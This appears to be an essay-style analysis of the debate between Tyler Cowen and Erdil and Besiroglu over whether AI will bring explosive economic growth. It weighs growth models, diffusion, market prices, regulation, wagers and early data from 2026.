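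The gains they calculate are small. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. If cognitive work made up a third of GDP and AI could do an unlimited amount of it, output would rise by only 18% (the formula gives 19%). But this assumes that the replaced workers do nothing. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the same approach would give about 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that it matters whether replaced workers are counted, though a one-off gain of 48% would sustain 30% annual growth for only about 18 months.

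Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that spreads over time, in the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. It then approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed pace at which people get better at their work.

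These forecasts rely on shaky measurements. To find out which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If its estimates of the pace of automation are halved, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers falls almost to zero. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor rejects the timing and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than even the faster simulation allows.

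Cowen told Patel that he sided with Jones, an expert who did not forecast very rapid growth, though he rejected Jones's earlier population-based model. The weak-links model supports Cowen's view that growth may speed up slowly, but it also supports Erdil and Besiroglu's conditional claim, because full automation in the model leads to explosive growth. Jones (2026) takes a similar middle position in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, written for the Journal of Economic Perspectives. He argues that growth may well accelerate, but only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. According to a note in the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), Jones began paid work at the AI company Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article.

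Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy had debated the historical evidence in *The Great Inflection* in spring 2023. They asked whether AI able to do the vast majority of human work would bring growth of about 20% a year for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half the tasks instantly, progress becomes twice as fast, but only once the replaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines take over 1% of the tasks every year while each remaining task needs 1% more work because new ideas are harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. This matches the twentieth century, which had steady automation and cost disease but no acceleration. Growth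 becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

Besiroglu answered that a few bottleneck tasks are not enough to block explosive growth. He said critics must show that AI cannot do many tasks, perhaps 25% or more, or that automation will take about a century. He suggested that with 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human labour. That figure is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If nobody changes jobs, three times as many digital workers would be enough at an elasticity of 0.5, but no number would be enough at one third.

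Clancy pointed out that machines had already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, who moved to other work, yet growth had not accelerated. Jones and Tonetti later estimated that US business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. This strengthens Clancy's point, because it suggests that automation has sustained growth for decades without speeding it up.

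Besiroglu replied that each past machine took over a small piece of production and required costly changes to the work around it. AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once, and more computing power could partly replace the engineers who used to design each machine. This is a good reason to expect a break with the past, but it assumes we will have such AI, and its arrival and cost are in dispute.

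### Why they use bottlenecks against an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu also rely on bottlenecks when they argue against a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the supply of computers barely grows. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon be waiting for results, much as Cowen's drug researchers wait for the regulator.

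This is consistent with forecasting explosive growth for the whole economy, because in that forecast chips, factories, power plants and workers all increase together. Besiroglu told Patel that Cowen should take his bottlenecks view "more seriously than he actually is", meaning that tasks may depend on one another more tightly than simple multiplication implies. Besiroglu still rejects Cowen's conclusion because he expects AI that can flexibly replace people to remove the main bottleneck, human labour.

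The remark is unfair to Cowen, whose worst-performer rule is already the strictest possible bottleneck, but it does show where they disagree. Cowen's bottlenecks are mostly people and the institutions they run, so they limit growth for as long as those people stay in the process. For his objection to hold after full automation, some input other than labour would have to grow too slowly to sustain explosive growth, and he has not shown that energy or any other input would.

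## Cowen's diffusion objection and the replies

Cowen's other main objection is that even if AI becomes able to do most work, firms, households and public bodies will take decades to reorganise around it. This objection would hold even if the growth models were right about full automation, because it concerns the years before it.

### Why Cowen expects AI to spread slowly

On stage with Patel, Cowen said he trusts AI experts on what AI will be able to do, and thinks most economists are "asleep" to it. He trusts the people who study diffusion on how fast a technology spreads, and says they never expect a rapid take-off. The weakness of this approach is that how fast a technology spreads depends partly on what it can do, and the technologies that diffusion scholars have studied needed people to run them.

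Cowen usually compares AI to electricity. He wrote in 2025 that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. Erdil described part of the reason for electricity's slow spread in an interview with Patel, while making a different point about invention. When Edison had a working light bulb around 1880, American homes had no electricity, so he also had to build power plants and run lines to the houses.

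Cowen thinks the equivalent work for AI is largely institutional. In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview with the founder of the AI company Sana, he said start-ups will often have to displace existing institutions, which can take a generation. He added that employers are as slow to tell a 40-year-old to relearn a whole job as they are to cut pay.

Cowen also relies on the historical growth record. Conversable Economist (2026) shows that American income per person has followed a 2% growth trend since 1870, a period that includes the introduction of electricity, cars and computers. Jones accepts this record but thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Cowen admits he can't explain why growth has been so steady, and he advises others who can't explain it not to make confident predictions far from 2%.

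Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation is that a scarce human workforce has limited growth. If they are right, past growth reveals little about an economy that does not depend on people. Patel asked Cowen what he would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever speed up. Cowen said he and the farmer would have agreed that it was going to take a long time. That answer is about timing and does not rule out another jump in growth.

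### What market prices imply

Cowen told Patel in 2024 that real (after-inflation) interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal". Expectations of rapid growth should raise real rates, because people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In a standard model, real rates rise by about one percentage point or more for each point of expected growth. Investors who were sure of 30% growth within a few years would therefore demand rates far above the usual few per cent.

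Interest rates are good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. An event that might happen after 2040 has much less effect on a ten-year loan made today. Interest rates also cannot show whether full automation would cause explosive growth, since investors may doubt that full automation is coming.

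Stock prices have since become less normal. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, attributes about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that such people had mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it had paid off.

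So investors had underestimated at least the demand for AI chips. But the boom in AI shares doesn't imply 30% growth. US GDP is about $34 trillion by Furman's figures, so even Cowen's half point would add more than $1.5 trillion a year to output after a decade. That could justify large gains for the few firms that supply the technology.

### What half a percentage point means

Cowen has always presented the half point as a guess, but in the Sana interview he gave some basis for it. He said that better software and inventory management raised American productivity by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998, so a gain of that size is possible. He accepts that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but thinks the limit is how fast people adopt it. The precedent may support a higher number, since the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI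 economy'*, puts broadband internet's contribution in the late 1990s at about one percentage point.

At 2% growth, an economy that starts at 100 reaches 200 after 35 years. At 2.5% it reaches 237, about 19% more. An economy growing by 30% a year would add 19% in about eight months.

Cowen still expected half a percentage point in January 2026, according to *Tyler Cowen* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview. He gave the same forecast in a May speech in New York, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. In that speech, he also said that 40% to 50% of the US economy would be "very slow to adjust", and that growth of 2.5% would be enough to make the $39 trillion national debt manageable.

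In the Sana interview, Cowen said he would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions began working as hard as they could to adopt AI. He saw no logical barrier to this, but thought it highly unlikely. When the interviewer suggested that he was assuming a human bottleneck in every domain, Cowen agreed. He expects some sectors to run on AI alone, but doesn't expect most of the economy to do so in the next 20 or 30 years. His forecast therefore assumes that full automation will not happen in that period.

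Cowen also argues that growth rates will leave out much of the benefit. A cure for pancreatic cancer, for example, would be new, so statisticians would have no earlier price to compare it with. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such gaps could hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. Free online content matters much less than longer lives, though, so the estimate is not really a reply to the medical example.

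### Workers that fit existing jobs

When Patel suggested that new AI products would take time to reach the market, Besiroglu replied that ChatGPT "grew extremely fast". Patel pointed out that ChatGPT was purely digital. People could also start using it without changing anything else about their work, which is not true of most of what Cowen has in mind.

Erdil's better reply was that current AI adds less to growth than it might because companies have to rearrange their work to take advantage of it. A drop-in AI worker would require much less rearranging, since companies already know how to take on new staff. Even in a particularly difficult job, he said, a new hire might take six months to become productive.

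Sana quotes Cowen as saying that the smarter AI gets, the harder it is for organisations to learn to work with it. That is plausible for a tool that people have to direct. But an AI that could do a whole job would adapt to the office, as a new employee does, so greater ability should make it easier to adopt. A company could also train one AI and copy it, whereas it has to train each person separately.

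However, new employees learn from colleagues who know the job, and a firm that replaced most of its staff at once would lose those colleagues. Quick training also doesn't help where the law requires a licensed doctor or where someone first has to build a robot.

Slow diffusion might also delay explosive growth without preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would not be explosive. But they think at most 30 to 40 years could pass between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. They add that the last tasks to be automated matter most, because those tasks are the final bottlenecks.

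The table shows why, using a case in which AI takes over 2.5% of tasks each year for 40 years and supplies 100 times as much input to each. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and no workers change tasks.

| Decade | Tasks automated by its end | Output by its end, starting at 100 | Average yearly growth from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 133 | 2.9% |
| Second | 50% | 198 | 4.1% |
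| Third | 75% | 388 | 7% |
| Fourth | 100% | 10,000 | 38% |

Growth stays below 10% a year for thirty years, and output then rises about elevenfold in the last four. Several decades of moderate growth would therefore not refute Erdil and Besiroglu. But even in the first decade, growth is far above Cowen's half a percentage point a year. On the same assumptions, his 19% gain after 35 years would mean that AI had taken over only about 16% of tasks. Even if all of those tasks were in the half of the economy that he expects to adapt well, AI would have taken over less than a third of the tasks there. His forecast therefore looks low even if he is right that the other half will adapt slowly.

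### Resistance and regulation

Cowen expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes the world. He told Patel that much of it would come from people who see the benefits but raised their children for a different world, and he didn't predict how the fight would end. In the May speech, he said that losing status hurts people more than gaining it pleases them, and that lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners are the most likely to lose it. These professionals have more political influence than most workers displaced by machines have had, which strengthens the objection.

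Erdil and Besiroglu think the gains are large enough to overcome resistance. Erdil said people judge how hard it is to deploy a technology from cases such as housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the benefits are much smaller. Besiroglu added that many Americans own homes or retirement accounts that would rise in value. But large total gains do not guarantee political support, particularly if wages collapse, as he and his colleagues expect after full automation. People with few assets would then have good reason to resist.

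Their other reply is that countries will differ. Erdil expects some to deploy AI much more freely and pull ahead, as some did in the Industrial Revolution, and others to copy them eventually. Explosive growth refers to world output, while Cowen's forecast is for the United States. If the United States deployed AI cautiously, its growth could therefore fit his forecast while the world as a whole grew explosively. For example, if countries producing a fifth of world output automated fully and grew by 50% a year while the rest stayed at 2%, world growth would start at about 12% and pass 30% after about five years.

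Erdil told Patel that regulation seemed the strongest argument against explosive growth. He said it would not be unreasonable to see a 10%, 15% or even 20% chance that governments coordinate restrictions worldwide and slow AI enough to prevent such growth. He agreed with Patel that the restrictions on human cloning show such coordination is possible, but thought it less likely for AI, which touches fewer taboos. Besiroglu added that cloning is also less valuable than AI.

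In their 2023 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu call it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect because some states value the weapons so highly. They also expect training to need less computing power, citing estimates that the amount needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Over ten years, that would cut the requirement by a factor of roughly 180 to 10,000, so regulators would need more and more surveillance to enforce a limit.

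Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had repealed the policies.

These arguments work better against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it. England tried to keep its technology from foreigners but let its own factories use it. Cheaper training would help someone build a forbidden AI in secret, but it wouldn't help a hospital hide that it had replaced its doctors. The paper lists bans on unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms as a possible artificial bottleneck. Many national rules of that kind could slow growth considerably without a global agreement, so Erdil's 10% to 20% covers only part of the political risk that Cowen describes.

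### Levels and growth rates

Erdil complained to Patel that economists answer a claim about growth rates with doubts about the level output can reach. They ask how much better a haircut, a flight or a restaurant meal could get. He called this special pleading, because economists would not make the same argument against slower growth that continued for longer. At 2% a year, output grows tenfold in about 116 years, and few economists think limits on improving such services rule this out.

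Other economists defend thinking in levels because it shows how much progress a growth rate would require. Clancy, in a passage that the think tank AEI quotes, points out that ten years of 20% growth would amount to about 90 years of progress. He adds that 90 years was long enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take the same approach in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. Because growth would have to rise gradually from today's 2%, a tenfold increase by 2041 would require even higher rates later. Their baseline is 4% to 5% a year, which would roughly double output in 15 years. They reject near-term double-digit growth but expect far more growth than Cowen does.

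Erdil is right that doubts about levels should be backed by numbers, and this method provides some. It shows how much people would have to build, invent and want within a set time, though it cannot show that a hundredfold rise is impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu use levels themselves when they argue that rapid automation would cause a one-off jump in output.

They also accept part of the objection. If the human population doubled, output could double while each person consumed the same as before. AI workers are not consumers in this sense, so each person would have to consume more to absorb the extra output from AI. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI failed to speed up research. They reply, as Besiroglu did when Patel asked who would consume the extra output, that most people could live far more richly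 than they do now, even with no new technology. This seems too optimistic, since some of what the wealthy buy, such as a house in the best location, is valuable because few people can have it.

Moll has bet money on his view, though Imas is not part of the bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak from a year or more earlier. They put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, which would be a fair bet if the chance of such growth were 20%. A win for MacAskill's side would refute Cowen's forecast, but a loss would provide little evidence about Erdil and Besiroglu's conditional claim, because the bet ends years before the dates either of them has predicted for full automation.

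Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, is closer to the claim. One way Barnett can win is if world growth becomes explosive, as the 2023 paper defines it, before 2043.

### What the figures from 2026 bear on

Slow growth in 2026 fits both views, because people still do nearly all paid work. The year's growth figures are evidence about how fast AI is spreading and how partial automation affects growth.

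The economist Nicholas Bloom presented a survey of executives that supports Cowen on diffusion, in a talk summarised by Princeton (2026). In the survey, 78% of firms used some form of AI, but 91% of respondents reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, respondents thought AI had added 0.24% to sales in total. They expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years, or about three-quarters of a point a year, which is not far from Cowen's forecast. The survey also weakens Besiroglu's ChatGPT example, since AI reached most of these firms quickly without yet changing much.

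National statistics are harder to interpret. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, reports that the US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment barely rose. That implies more output per worker, but output has outpaced employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic reading, in which productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". On this view, productivity dips while firms pay to reorganise around a new technology and rises once they finish. If this is right, diffusion is further along than Cowen thinks, but one year of faster growth is not enough to establish it.

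Furman simulated the data-centre boom with the Federal Reserve's economic model and estimated that it had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the stock market boom included. The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. These effects come from spending and would appear even if AI never did any useful work. Furman leaves productivity out of the simulation and calls the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large".

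His figure for the spending itself, about 2.5% of US GDP a year on data centres and the equipment in them, is more relevant to the 30% claim. In Erdil and Besiroglu's workforce model, an economy that saves 20% of its output and puts 70% of those savings into AI workers spends 14% of its output on them. Current spending, though historic, is less than a fifth of that share.

Anthropic has published three growth scenarios, which Coyle gives as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Each shows what would follow from a different set of assumptions, so they are not evidence for either side. The lowest is close to Cowen's forecast. The highest is only about half the threshold for explosive growth, but it describes partial automation, since unemployment is 12% and most people who want work still have it.

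*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, calls a large survey of economists' forecasts the best set of estimates available for some time to come. Asked to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, the economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in their forecasts. Like Cowen and his critics, they differ mostly over what a given level of AI would do to the economy. But they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in the rapid scenario, so their 3.5% is not a forecast for full automation.
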